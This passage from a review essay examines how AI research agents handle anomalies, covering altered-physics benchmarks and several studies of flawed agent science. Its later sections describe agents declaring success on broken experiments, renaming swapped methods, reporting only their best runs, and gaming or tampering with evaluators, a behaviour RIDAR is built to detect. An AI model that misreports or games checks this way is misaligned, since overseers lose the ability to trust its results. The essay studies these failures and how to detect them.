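The measure mostly reflects the number of photons. A typical electron event at 10 metres has 114 photons and a typical muon event has 14, and more photons make a very late arrival more likely. Suppose nearly all of an electron's photons arrive within 20 ns, but one arrives at 100 ns. The first quarter of the range is then 25 ns long and includes almost every photon, however gradually the burst began. At 25 metres, where both particles produce about four photons, the difference disappears. With a fixed window of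 1 ns, the same events at 10 metres show more early light for muons than for electrons.

None of the three agents did this second calculation, so they never saw a number that contradicted their explanation. They noticed that the separation faded with distance and limited their claims accordingly, but they didn't correct their explanation of why the measure worked at close range. Only four of Eulig's seven cases involve a contradiction in numbers the agent had already computed.

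The agents also had direct evidence about the physics. The simulator labels the origin of each photon, and 20–30% of the photons in muon events came from secondary electrons. In 16 of the 20 Opus episodes, the agent didn't mention this source of light.

### Two checks

Eulig proposes a regime-shift check for explanations that claim to hold generally. A reviewer uses the explanation to predict which particle will have the higher value at a distance the agent didn't use to support its claim, then looks up the result at that distance or runs one more simulation. If the prediction fails, a person examines the claim before anyone relies on it. For instance, Flash's argument that electrons have the larger spread at all distances fits its data at 10 metres but fails at 20.

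This check flags episode 19 and the three Gemini cases. It needs only the agent's claim and a trustworthy source of new data, so researchers could use it on problems whose answers nobody knows. It doesn't flag the three open-ended cases, so for those Eulig uses a recomputation check, in which the reviewer applies the known good measure to the agent's data and finds that muons have more early light. This second check works only for replications and benchmark tasks, because the reviewer must know the right measure in advance.

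Together the checks flag all seven cases, but Eulig designed them after classifying the episodes, so this result isn't an estimate of how many new cases they would catch. A wrong explanation can also pass the checks by making a correct prediction.

Whether the check catches the error depends on how the reviewer words the prediction. In episode 19, the simplest prediction is that muons have a larger spread than electrons at 10 metres, which is correct (6.73 against 6.52). The check catches the error only if the reviewer also predicts the size of the spread, or that the gap between the particles is largest at the shortest distance.

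A correct explanation can also fail the check by chance. Muons had more early light in every run at 10, 17 and 20 metres, but the order reversed in 11 of 26 runs at 25 metres. A reviewer who tested the correct explanation with one run at 25 metres would wrongly flag it about 42% of the time. More events would make the order more reliable, but any real difference at that distance seems very small. With about 500 events per particle, early light averaged 0.428 for muons and 0.418 for electrons, too close to help classify individual events.

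### One task and one coder

Eulig claims only that these failures exist, and the study is too small to show how common they are. Even if open-ended agents succeeded 40% of the time, five in a row would fail about 8% of the time. The four cases came from 20 Opus episodes that combined four different prompts, including one that gave the agent the answer, so 20% isn't an estimate of how often agents make this error in ordinary research. The Gemini models had only one episode per prompt and ran in a simpler scaffold than Claude, so the effect of the model can't be separated from that of the scaffold.

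All the evidence comes from one simulated detector, and Eulig alone classified the episodes, after they had finished. The simulation data are public, so others can check the numbers, but deciding what an explanation claims takes judgement. For example, one of the open-ended agents wrote that "electrons have a higher early fraction than muons". That is true of the relative measure the agent used, and false only if "early" means the first nanosecond. A second coder who didn't know Eulig's verdicts would show how much such readings vary. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which examines misreported numbers in agents' papers, says that no known study compares verdicts on the integrity of agents' reports with blinded human labels, claim by claim.

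### Artefacts presented as discoveries

In Eulig's seven cases, the results were sound but the explanations were wrong. An agent can also present an artefact as a discovery, which Eulig calls "bug-as-insight reframing". Eulig includes this in a list of seven failures attributed to *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced The AI Scientist, a system that produces machine-learning papers from the first idea to the finished manuscript.

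The label may come from someone else's summary, since the documentation for *academic research skills*, a set of tools for writing papers with AI, has the same seven items in the same order. In the version of the paper with a long supplement, which lists the same eight authors in a different order, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) write that the system lacks "taste", meaning the ability to tell a strange result caused by a bug from an important discovery. This is their judgement after watching it work, not a measured rate.

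A coding error turned into an idea in one of the system's papers on diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. The system gave its model a "global" branch that processed the original input and a "local" branch that processed an "upscaled" version, with a learned weight to balance them. On one dataset, the mismatch between generated and real data fell by 12.8%. In the paper, the system attributed this improvement to the balance between global structure and local detail, and cited changes in the weight as evidence that the model shifted its focus between the two.

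Yamada and colleagues found an error in the upscaling and concluded that it amounted to just one more linear layer. Such a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix U and adds a constant b. The next step in the local branch was also linear, with its own matrix W and constant c, and two linear steps in a row reduce to one:

W(Ux + b) + c = (WU)x + (Wb + c).

The local branch could therefore compute only the kinds of function that the global branch could, and nothing in its design directed it towards local detail. The improvement on that dataset may still be real. Yamada and colleagues suggest that the branches could have specialised in some other way, though they say this needs further investigation. The case thus combines a real improvement with an explanation that rests on a bug. (On another dataset, the system's paper described a 3.3% worsening as an improvement.)

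In other cases the result itself is an artefact. Yamada and colleagues report that in language-modelling experiments, the system's code commonly leaked information to the model about the later text it was supposed to predict. The model then got an impressive score because it had been given part of the answer.

*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) also mentions a case from an automated physical laboratory, in which an autonomous system for making materials produced claims about novelty and yield that later needed correction or were disputed. The machine-learning cases are clearer examples, because a disputed claim is not necessarily an artefact.

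Even a modest conclusion can rest on an unnoticed flaw in the data. The AI Scientist wrote a paper that scored above the average acceptance threshold at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. The paper reported that a technique meant to help neural networks generalise to new arithmetic problems had not worked. But the system had generated the problems at random without checking for duplicates, and about 57% of the test set also appeared in the training set. A network could answer those problems from memory, which would make any effect on generalisation harder to detect. The workshop's reviewers gave the paper 6, 7 and 6 out of 10 and asked for a clearer rationale and tests on other kinds of network. Yamada and colleagues found the overlap when they examined the code.

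## Whether agents find an explanation outside the familiar one

The right explanation for Eulig's muons was in textbook physics, and the agents only had to find it. An investigation is harder when every hypothesis the agent has considered is wrong. The agent will then choose the best of these wrong hypotheses, however carefully it compares them, and may become very confident in its choice.

### Confidence in the better of two bad hypotheses

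Suppose an agent considers two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, with a prior probability of one half each. It then collects data D that have a probability of one in a million under H₁ and one in ten million under H₂. By Bayes' rule,

P(H₁ | D) = (0.5 × 10⁻⁶) / (0.5 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.5 × 10⁻⁷) = 10/11 ≈ 0.91.

The agent ends up 91% confident in a hypothesis under which its data had a one-in-a-million chance. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities of the listed hypotheses add up to 1 whatever the data are, which hides how badly both hypotheses predicted the data. King warns of this effect and recommends checking the predictions themselves.

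A hypothesis can be right even if it gives the observed data a low probability. Any particular sequence of 20 tosses of a fair coin has a probability of about one in a million. A posterior predictive check instead tests whether the data look like what the hypothesis usually produces. The agent simulates many datasets from its favoured hypothesis, picks a feature such as the number of heads, and counts how often the simulations are as extreme as the real data on that feature. A sequence with 10 heads passes the check for a fair coin and one with 20 heads fails, although the two exact sequences are equally probable.

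If the check fails, the data may contain an artefact, or the list of hypotheses may be incomplete. Suppose the agent rules out an artefact and thinks of H₃, which gives the data a probability of one in a thousand. Even if H₃ gets a prior of only 1%, with H₁ and H₂ sharing the rest equally, its posterior probability is 95% and H₁'s is 5%. But the agent has to come up with H₃ itself, because the check doesn't generate hypotheses.

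How hard it is for an agent to find an unfamiliar explanation depends on what the familiar one is missing. In Newton's law of gravity, the force between two masses falls as r⁻², where r is the distance between them. If the true force falls as r⁻²·³, the agent needs only a new parameter value, which a fitting program can find once the exponent is free to vary. If the force also decays exponentially with distance, the agent needs a new formula, though still one containing only masses and distances. If unseen matter is pulling on the visible bodies, no formula that includes only the visible bodies will work, and the agent needs a new concept. Kuhn was interested in anomalies mainly because they can lead to new concepts, but most tests of agents require only a new parameter value or formula.

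### A changed exponent

*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* introduced Synthetic Universes in September 2026, a benchmark that pairs textbook laws with altered ones. In the altered worlds, gravity falls as r⁻²·³, drag grows with speed to the power 1.6 instead of 1, and a spring's force grows with displacement to the power 1.3 instead of 1. These laws differ from the textbook ones only in their exponents, but an altered pendulum needs a new formula. The agent, Claude Code with Python, must report a law based on a table of observations. The table uses neutral variable names, much as Zhang and Li hid the names of genes. The grading software tests the law's predictions on unseen data and separately checks whether the law matches the one that generated the data.

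One agent in the altered gravity world rejected the inverse-square law because the orbit precessed. Under that law, a planet's closest point to its sun stays in the same place from one orbit to the next, whatever the mass or starting speed. For a nearly circular orbit under a force proportional to r⁻ᵖ, the planet travels 360°/√(3 − p) between closest approaches. That is 360° for p = 2 and 430° for p = 2.3, the exponent in the altered world, so the closest point there moves forward by about 70° each time. The agent estimated the exponent at about 2.30.

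Four of the five altered-gravity runs recovered the exponent, but only one predicted the orbit accurately over the long term. A plausible reason is that small errors in the fitted constants accumulate over many orbits.

The results for drag were the reverse. All five runs predicted the motion well enough to pass, but only one recovered the altered law. In one of the others, the agent let the exponent vary and found a best fit near 1.54, close to the true 1.6, but chose ordinary linear drag because it was simpler. The linear law's normalised errors were 0.023 on the continuation of the data and 0.084 from new starting conditions, both within the limit of 0.10. Drag slows a body towards rest under either law, so the paths can be similar.

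The agent had evidence against the familiar law in its own output but disregarded it. The paper doesn't report how much better the free exponent fitted, so it's unclear whether this was a mistake. Scientists, too, prefer a simpler law when an extra parameter barely improves the fit, and a planned analysis of whether the data could distinguish the laws was unfinished. A careful report would still have mentioned the fitted exponent of 1.54.

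The experiment also does not show that prior knowledge held the agents back. Of the 60 planned trials, 22 had grades, and only two of these were controls with textbook laws. The agents passed both controls on both measures, prediction and recovery of the law. In the 20 trials with altered laws, they passed on prediction in eight and recovered the law in five, and two of the failures were answers that the software could not parse. Two controls are too few to tell how often these agents succeed when the law is familiar.

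In another pair of worlds, the task was to find a conserved quantity. Agents repeatedly found one that the designer had not intended, and it was conserved to within numerical error. The grader gave them no credit for recovering the mechanism. The paper treats this as a flaw in the benchmark and leaves those worlds out of its main conclusions.

### Altered formulas

NewtonBench tests agents on altered laws at a much larger scale. It has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, and its designers change well-known laws while keeping the units consistent, as *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) gives the example of gravity that falls off with distance as r⁻¹·⁵. The agent chooses its own experiments and has to recover the exact form of the hidden equation. According to *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic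 Exploration* (2026), each area has 27 tasks, one for each combination of three levels of equation difficulty, three versions of the law and three levels of complexity in the surrounding system. In the harder settings, the altered law is one of several equations that determine the agent's measurements.

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best models solved roughly 30% of the complex tasks and that a very small amount of noise halved performance. Noise makes an exact formula harder for anyone to recover. It may also give an agent a reason to dismiss a departure from the familiar law, as the possibility of error did for Gorman's participants, but the success rates don't distinguish between these effects.

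*LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out that agents in NewtonBench start with the relevant variables already identified. The tasks therefore require a new formula, or sometimes just a new exponent, but never a new concept.

Agents may also find a better formula but not submit it. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* reports that, on real scientific data, models generated better laws than they could reliably select, so they sometimes passed over the best candidate. Similarly, the drag agent fitted an exponent near the true one but reported another.

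### A gap that no hypothesis points to

A posterior predictive check works only on data the agent has collected. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (Cang, 2026) shows how a common way of choosing experiments can keep an agent from finding the result that would contradict all its hypotheses.

The agent has to find an equation for a quantity y that depends on two inputs, x₁ and x₂. (A third input has no effect.) As x₂ runs from 0 to 10, y declines smoothly except for a narrow peak that covers 7% of the range. The four starting measurements all miss the peak. In each of 12 rounds, the agent proposes up to three equations and chooses two new points to measure, and software fits the equations and ranks them by

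BIC = χ² + k ln N,

where χ² measures how badly the equation fits, k is its number of adjustable parameters, and N is the number of measurements. Lower is better. Adding a peak to the equation takes three more parameters (height, centre and width), which cost 3 ln 20 ≈ 9 points when there are 20 measurements. Before anyone has measured inside the peak, the extra term gains nothing in return. A single measurement there that misses the smooth curve by ten times the noise adds about 100 to that curve's χ², easily enough to justify the new term.

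The leading equations before that point are all smooth curves that differ slightly near x₂ = 0 and agree almost everywhere else, including where the peak is. An agent that follows the standard experimental-design rule of measuring where its hypotheses disagree therefore keeps returning to x₂ = 0. GPT-6.1-Sol followed this rule closely, although its top three equations typically differed by less than the noise in one measurement. It measured inside the peak region in one of 32 trials and solved none. Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed the rule less closely, reached the region in 19 trials and solved seven. Choosing points at random would have reached the region in 82% of trials (1 − 0.93²⁴ ≈ 0.82), and repeatedly halving the widest gap in x₂ reached it in all 32.

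Part of Sonnet's success came from choosing whole numbers for x₂, a habit unrelated to hypotheses. Both agents did this about four times out of five. Sonnet reached 19 of the 23 peak regions that contained a whole number and none of the nine that lay between two whole numbers.

Sonnet usually handled a large anomaly well once it had measured one. The agent reached the peak region in 32 of Cang's 64 Sonnet trials, and in 19 of those it took a measurement that differed from the smooth curve by at least ten times the noise. A peak term then entered the top-ranked equation in 16 of the 19. The agent solved nine of the 11 trials in which it got this strong signal by round 9, but none of the eight in which it got the signal later. It solved two of the 13 trials with only weaker signals.

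Cang also reports that Sonnet solved all ten trials in which it measured three or more positions across the peak, and none of the 17 in which it measured only one. This comparison overstates the effect of the extra measurements, because an agent that already suspects a peak has a reason to measure there again. Still, an agent can't determine a peak's height, centre and width from one point.

These agents had some advantages over an ordinary research agent. Software fitted and ranked their equations and displayed each equation's error at every measured point, so a large misfit was hard to overlook. They also needed only to add a new term to a formula. But the experiment shows why handling anomalies well is not enough, since an agent can revise its hypotheses readily and still take all its measurements where they are unlikely to fail. Wason's participants had the same problem when they tested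 only triads that fitted their guess.

### Hidden matter and extra dimensions

DiscoverPhysics, by Wiemann and colleagues, has 22 simulated worlds, some of which require a new concept. In each world, the agent releases test particles and receives noisy records of their paths. Some worlds have a familiar kind of force with an unusual formula. Others contain invisible particles that act like dark matter, several kinds of particle that interact differently, or an extra dimension. After a fixed number of rounds, the agent submits a program that predicts motion and a written explanation. To pass, the agent must predict the motion of new particles with a normalised error below 10% and score at least 0.9 out of 1 for its explanation, which a language model grades against an expert-written rubric.

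Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 26% of worlds on a single attempt and half of them at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 22% and 36%, respectively. The claim in the paper's abstract that the strongest agents pass half of the worlds therefore refers to the best agent with five attempts. Both models consistently failed in worlds with important hidden structure, such as dark matter, three kinds of particle or extra dimensions.

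GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions of the 11 models, but its explanations scored slightly lower than Opus's. Its explanation score stopped improving after about four rounds of experiments, even though its prediction error kept falling, whereas Opus's explanations improved with every increase in rounds. Wiemann and colleagues interpret GPT-5.5's plateau as a tendency to "lock in a candidate law early" and adjust its parameters instead of reconsidering the whole explanation. An agent that does this keeps improving its predictions with the wrong kind of law, so the falling error can be mistaken for evidence that the law is right.

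The review of individual failures is consistent with this reading. GPT-5.5 failed mostly because it never considered the right kind of law, while Opus's failures were spread more widely across its choice of experiments and its monitoring of its own work. Across both models, the main cause was too little experimentation. In one run, the agent took measurements at too few times to see that the force changed, so it never collected data that would have contradicted a constant force.

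The prompt warns agents that the laws may differ from those of our universe, whereas real researchers have to work out for themselves that familiar laws may not hold. The hidden concepts also already exist in physics. Physicists have written about dark matter and extra dimensions for decades, and language models are trained on text about both. DiscoverPhysics therefore tests whether an agent will try a known concept when the obvious ones fail, and a pass would not show that it could invent a new one. King calls it an unresolved challenge to build a machine that can change its own representational language and form concepts its designers never specified.

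### An AI scientist in secret worlds

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) tested whether language models can discover rules unlike any they have seen. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) placed an agent system called Albert in five artificial worlds modelled loosely on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference. Each world has three to six simulated instruments and around five rules that make experiments turn out quite differently than they would on Earth.

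Albert divides the work among several roles. An explorer makes the first observations. A theorist then proposes competing hypotheses with experiments to test them, a director picks one, and a technician carries out the experiment. This cycle repeats for up to 24 hours or until the director decides the theory is complete. When the record gets too long, another agent summarizes the older part, which could lose an odd result that no agent has explained yet.

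GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, where Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini 3.5 Flash found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics, and those worlds had some rules that no model tested found. Both models scored considerably higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These are best-case figures, because Rowstron and Chadha count only the best of three runs in each world. A model with a 30% chance of finding every rule in one run would have a 66% chance of doing so at least once in three. Rowstron and Chadha also don't penalize false rules, so an agent that finds three real rules and invents two more scores the same as one that finds only the three. This matters a good deal for assessing how agents handle anomalies, because a false rule may be an anomaly that the agent explained away.

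Rowstron and Chadha keep the rules secret so that they don't end up in training data. Outsiders therefore can't tell which rules need a new concept and which need only an unfamiliar formula. In another version of the text, *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (2026), Rowstron and Chadha mention the long-standing criticism that language models can't invent new categories. They are not sure the criticism holds up, and they ask for ideas for experiments that could settle it.

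### Mechanisms for unsolved problems

Artificial worlds have known answers, which makes grading easier but leaves out much of what makes research hard. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses 26 partly solved research problems from fields such as neuroscience, astrophysics and plasma physics. Each begins with observations that challenge current understanding. The agent runs experiments in a simulator or a similar environment for up to four hours, then submits its proposed mechanism as both a written explanation and a program.

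Grading has three parts. Two language models first check that the mechanism respects basic assumptions of the field. The program's predictions on unseen data then earn a score for accuracy. Finally, the two models judge whether the mechanism yields answers to a list of questions that experts helped write, 306 in all. For an Antarctic ice shelf, for example, the questions include why ice deforms differently under compression and extension. The combined score is

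(accuracy points + insight points) / (total points available),

or zero if the mechanism breaks any of the basic assumptions.

| Agent | Combined score (%) | Predictive accuracy (%) | Insights (%) | Problems with a broken assumption (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 29.8 | 47.4 | 42.4 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.7 | 47.4 | 29.4 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.3 | 42.9 | 36.2 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.4 | 41.9 | 25.9 | 17 |
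| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.4 | 42.7 | 26.9 | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 14.6 | 29.9 | 24.4 | 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.9 | 28.8 | 25.2 | 16 |
| Human scientists | 63.7 | 48.8 | 69.7 | 0 |

The best agents predict almost as well as the human solutions (the overall figures don't support the abstract's claim that they do better), but their mechanisms explain far less. Accuracy is also a weak guide to insight. When Geng and colleagues compared pairs of agents on the same problem, the more accurate agent had the lower insight score about 40% of the time.

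The gap with humans is probably smaller than it looks. The human entry is the current published research on each problem, and scientists had far longer than four hours to produce it. Some of the insight questions also come from that research, so an agent that found a different but equally good explanation would get no credit for it unless it answered one of the questions. But the experts thought some of the automated grades were too generous. One expert, a fusion scientist, compared Claude Fable 5.1's work on a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor, to that of a master's student.

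An agent can score highly without inventing a concept, because many of the questions are about things scientists have already worked out. But the agent has to decide which quantities matter, whereas NewtonBench specifies them.

Experts also read the records of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on neuroscience and plasma physics problems, and found that the agents often treated matching a result as explaining it. In a problem about how a worm zigzags towards food, an agent adjusted the strength of connections between neurons until the simulation matched a target response, then presented those values as the mechanism. Many settings could produce the same response, so the match alone doesn't show that the worm works that way. Agents also based explanations on choices they never justified, such as which neurons to read out. Once they had observed an effect, they stopped without asking what caused it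 or what would follow from it.

In the tokamak problem, Fable 5.1 recognised that a result might be a numerical artefact of the simulation's minimum diffusivity. It could have tested this by lowering the minimum and rerunning the simulation, but it didn't.

The agents' notebooks also contain better responses. In a simulated worm nervous system, Fable 5.1 found that slightly stronger stimulation made almost all 114 cells fire together, including cells with no direct connection to those it had stimulated. It recorded this as "Surprise 1" and suggested that someone map the threshold, but it chose weaker stimuli for its own data so that its mechanism would not have to explain the effect. On another worm problem, GPT-6 Astra wrote that "No navigation mechanism has been established" and that the task left key signals undefined. The experts rightly cite both records as examples of incomplete work,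 but neither agent used an untested explanation to hide what was missing.

In three of the 26 problems, agents study open-weight language models. Agents can easily repeat and vary these experiments, so they have less reason than a laboratory robot to leave an anomaly unchecked. Their accuracy and insight scores were both relatively low. The expert review didn't cover these problems, so it's unclear from the scores whether the agents fixed on an early hypothesis, explained away contrary results or never ran the right experiment.

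## Failed experiments reported as successes

An agent that cannot explain a result can still report it honestly, as GPT-6 Astra did when it wrote that it had not established how the worm navigates. But agents also write papers that their own logs contradict. This can happen in three ways:

- Error: the agent misreads a log, takes a number from the wrong file or misses a bug, and reports what it takes to be true.
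- Selective reporting: every number in the paper may be accurate, but the agent leaves out results that count against its claim.
- Deliberate deception: the agent has registered that a claim is false or unsupported, and makes it anyway so that readers will believe it.

Researchers who compare a paper with the logs can usually find contradictions and often find omissions, but it is much harder to establish whether the agent meant to mislead. The best evidence would be a trace in which the agent states the truth shortly before reporting something else, and even then the agent may have lost track of its earlier statement.

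### An impossible improvement

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (2025), Beel, Kan and Baumgart reported an early independent test of The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana had released in 2024. They used GPT-4o as the base model and asked the system for ways to reduce the energy use of recommender systems. They had to supply a working program, a dataset of film ratings and two starting ideas, to which the system added ten more.

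Five of the 12 experiments never ran because the system could not fix its coding errors. These failures misled no one, since they produced no papers. The other seven each led to a paper, and four of those papers contained wrong or invented numbers. Beel and colleagues do not say how many of the numbers were wrong and how many were invented.

One of the experiments concerned cross-validation, a way to estimate how well a model will perform on new data. In standard k-fold cross-validation, a researcher divides the data into k parts, trains the model k times with a different part held back for testing each time, and averages the scores. The newer e-fold method saves energy by choosing a smaller number of parts, e, during the procedure. The AI Scientist planned to try e = 2, 3, 4 and 5, but its code kept e at 2 and failed to rerun the k-fold baseline. In its results, e-fold outperformed k-fold.

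Beel and colleagues call this outcome impossible, because e-fold can save energy but can at best match k-fold's performance. Chance might produce a small difference in a single comparison, but that would not show an advantage. The result was therefore an anomaly in the agent's favour. Checking the code would have revealed the fixed value of e, but the system accepted the result, as researchers do when they debug only unwelcome results.

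In another case, the system claimed to have developed an energy-efficient algorithm. Training time had fallen from 116 to 115 seconds, but memory use had risen. The paper did not discuss whether the one-second reduction was more than noise, or how the extra memory affected energy use.

The AI Scientist includes an automated reviewer, which recommended rejecting all seven papers. The reviewer missed the flawed results and mostly objected to other things, such as the use of a single dataset. It also rejected nine out of ten papers by human researchers, including four that a conference had accepted, so its rejections were weak evidence that a paper was flawed.

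These cases look like errors, since nothing in them indicates that the system recognised the problems and hid them. Beel and colleagues conclude that it cannot critically assess its own results. Sakana acknowledged "occasional flaws" at the release, and the developers' 2026 paper describes similar faults, including the upscaling bug in the diffusion experiment. Seven papers are too few to give a reliable rate (four out of seven has a 95% interval of 18% to 90%). All seven used the same dataset and starting program, and the base model dates from May 2024.

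### Success declared on a broken experiment

Later agents wrote better code but still reported successes that had not occurred. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) ran four machine-learning ideas through a pipeline of six agents, and three of the four projects failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro planned the experiments and evaluated the results, while Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the programs and the papers.

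One of the three concerned world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. Such models usually learn to reconstruct images pixel by pixel. The plan was to have them reconstruct a separate vision model's representation of the image instead, and to compare this approach with an established system called Dreamer. The coding agent rewrote Dreamer in a different software library but passed it zeros in place of the real rewards, so the component that learns how valuable each situation is had nothing to learn from. Another line of code kept the new training signal from reaching the part of the model it was supposed to train.

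The rewritten Dreamer scored 95% below published results, but the agent reported "Hypothesis successfully validated!", saying that the new method matched the baseline. Even if the scores did match, this was no evidence for the idea, because two systems that cannot learn the task will both do badly at it.

A separate evaluation agent caught the failure. It rated the experiment's fidelity to the plan as low and found that the setup did not allow a valid test. But Trehan and Chopra also saw evaluations that repeated the claim of success and ignored basic problems. They traced this to the evaluator's reliance on the coding agent's own summary reports instead of the raw logs.

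Another project was meant to combine a world model with a form of tree search. When training completed less than 1% of the required steps in an hour, the coding agent replaced the tree search with a simpler method but kept the original name. The test environment was also so easy that the simpler method and its baseline both avoided almost every catastrophe, and the experiment could not show which was better. The evaluation agent flagged both problems here too.

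The successful project shows that an agent can also handle a failure well. It tested whether inconsistent answers from a language model reveal an attempt to bypass the model's safety training. When the method failed, the agent responsible for revisions changed the paper's topic to why. The paper reports that the method missed 85% to 98% of the attacks. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions, including this one.

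People were partly responsible for that honesty, however. Some of the experiment's output was degenerate, and no agent flagged it until a person intervened. The first drafts emphasised the positives and described the work as the "first ever comprehensive assessment" of the method, although it covered few datasets and baselines. Trehan and Chopra used one of two rounds of editing to tone down such claims.

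Trehan and Chopra call this pattern overexcitement, which leaves open whether the agents knew better. In the Dreamer project, the log records the discovery that the rewards were dummies, but they don't say whether the agent declared success before or after that discovery. If it declared success first, it made an error and later found the cause; otherwise, it disregarded something it had already written down. They observed only four projects, so they can't estimate how often agents do this.

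### Results that never reach the paper

A paper can mislead even if every number in it is correct. Suppose an agent tests ten versions of a method, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and chance shifts each test score with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best of the ten scores will be about 83% on average. If the agent reports only that version, the score is real, but the three-point improvement comes only from picking the highest score. On new data, the same version would score about 80%.

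*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) found four hidden failures in AI scientist systems: selection after the fact, choosing inappropriate benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, and misusing performance measures. All four can make an ineffective method look effective. For example, an agent can pick a dataset that favors the method, or replace a measure that shows no improvement with one that does.

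According to *RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026), the audit found that systems used only part of a dataset or made up their own data without documenting it, and that they selected experiments in a way that favoured test-set performance. Neither fault proves an intention to mislead. A system that ranks its experiments by test score and writes up the best one will always report selectively, whether or not it recognises the problem in its reasoning.

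Readers can hardly detect these faults from the paper alone. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah built a dataset of cases for auditing, and that auditors who saw only the paper judged 53.7% of them correctly. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would get 50%. Accuracy rose to 81.5% when auditors also had the workflow records. Almost one verdict in five was still wrong, and because the cases were constructed, accuracy on ordinary papers could differ.

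*Beyond fabrication* reports that agents in another study, a benchmark called InnovationEval (Owen, 2026), ran many almost identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. Their transcripts show that they knew they were doing this, but they mentioned it only in passing or not at all. When Owen removed the selection that went beyond the task's rules, little of the claimed improvement remained. The agents may not have realized that the practice was misleading, but these cases are harder to dismiss as oversights than the fixed value of e.

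### Fourteen kinds of violation

Siow and colleagues built RIDAR to find such problems automatically in complete traces. They listed 14 "research integrity violations" from their own experience with agents, then refined the list with 17 AI researchers who annotated traces.

| Stage | Violation | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Novelty gaming | Presents existing methods or known conclusions as original |
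| Ideas | Novelty verification evasion | Claims to be first without a search for that specific claim, or without reading the closest earlier work |
| Literature | Citation fabrication | Cites a paper that doesn't exist, or gives a real one the wrong authors, title, venue or year |
| Literature | Citation misrepresentation | Cites a real paper for something it does not support |
| Experiments | Constraint violation | Breaks an explicit limit on data, tools, computing, time or method |
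| Experiments | Result fabrication | Reports a result or a run that never happened |
| Experiments | Selective reporting | Leaves out finished results that are unfavourable |
| Experiments | Experiment design gaming | Sets up the test in advance so that the method can hardly fail |
| Experiments | Outcome-dependent design change | Changes the design after seeing results, in a way that favours the outcome |
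| Experiments | Test-case exploitation | Lets the evaluation data shape the method |
| Experiments | Evaluator gaming | Raises the score by exploiting how the scoring program works |
| Experiments | Evaluator tampering | Alters the scoring program without truthful disclosure |
| Writing | Scientific reporting manipulation | Describes work in a way that the records contradict |
| Writing | Contribution inflation | Overstates a result's scope or certainty, or conceals an important limitation |

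The list separates selective reporting from other faults, but not error from deception. Although some of the names imply intent, the definitions depend on what the agent did. An agent commits "scientific reporting manipulation" whether it misreads its own table or knowingly misstates it.

RIDAR uses two agents. The proposing agent, which runs on GLM-5.3, reads the research agent's trace one segment at a time and keeps a notebook of the task's goals, its constraints and the results so far. It picks out experiments, plans, claims and uses of sources, and answers a fixed list of questions about each. For a claim, it checks whether the numbers match the records, whether words like "all" or "verified" go beyond what the research agent tested, and whether unfavourable results appear in the conclusion. It then proposes possible violations, each tied to specific lines of the trace.

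The verifying agent, which runs on GPT-5.6 Sol, accepts or rejects each proposal and assigns it to one of the 14 types. It also searches the trace for violations the proposing agent missed. Siow and colleagues chose different base models for the two agents because language models tend to favour their own output. Ordinary software makes sure the agents cover every segment, and checks line references and figures where precision matters.

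To test the detector, the 17 experts annotated 60 traces with an average length of almost 800 steps. RIDAR's precision, the share of its findings that match an expert's annotation, was 87.1%. Its recall, the share of the experts' annotations that it found, was 83.3%. The usual summary of the two is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which gives 85.2%. If a match also has to have the same type, F1 falls to 72.5%. One reason is that experts sometimes recorded two violations where RIDAR recorded one. In one trace, a model had written picture captions with the test questions and answers in front of it, and the agent then used these captions in the test and described the evaluation as objective. The experts counted an exploited test and a false description, while RIDAR reported both as one exploited test.

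Siow and colleagues then applied RIDAR to 300 new traces. Six agents, including Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenCode with Kimi K3, each attempted 50 tasks. Thirty tasks required a complete machine-learning research project, and the other twenty required improving a score on a data-science or mathematics problem. RIDAR flagged 3,964 violations, an average of 13.2 per trace, with at least one in 299 of the 300 traces. Reporting manipulation accounted for 1,541 of these and contribution inflation for 741, together 57.6% of the total.

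### The seriousness of a typical finding

The total counts every finding equally, whether it is a reference with the wrong year or an experiment that never took place. More than half of the findings are misdescriptions or exaggerations of real work, the two most common types. Siow and colleagues describe one case of each.

In the first, an agent combined several image classifiers to diagnose plant diseases. To check whether its choice of classifiers was stable, it repeated the selection on 40 random resamples of its data. One classifier was selected in 38 of the 40, but two others in only 25 and 22. The agent then added a fourth classifier without repeating the analysis. It reported that the selected core had appeared in more than 90% of resamples, and called the final combination validated. Only one of the four classifiers had appeared that often. The misstatement would lead a reader to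 trust the choice of classifiers too much, but it doesn't affect the combination's predictions.

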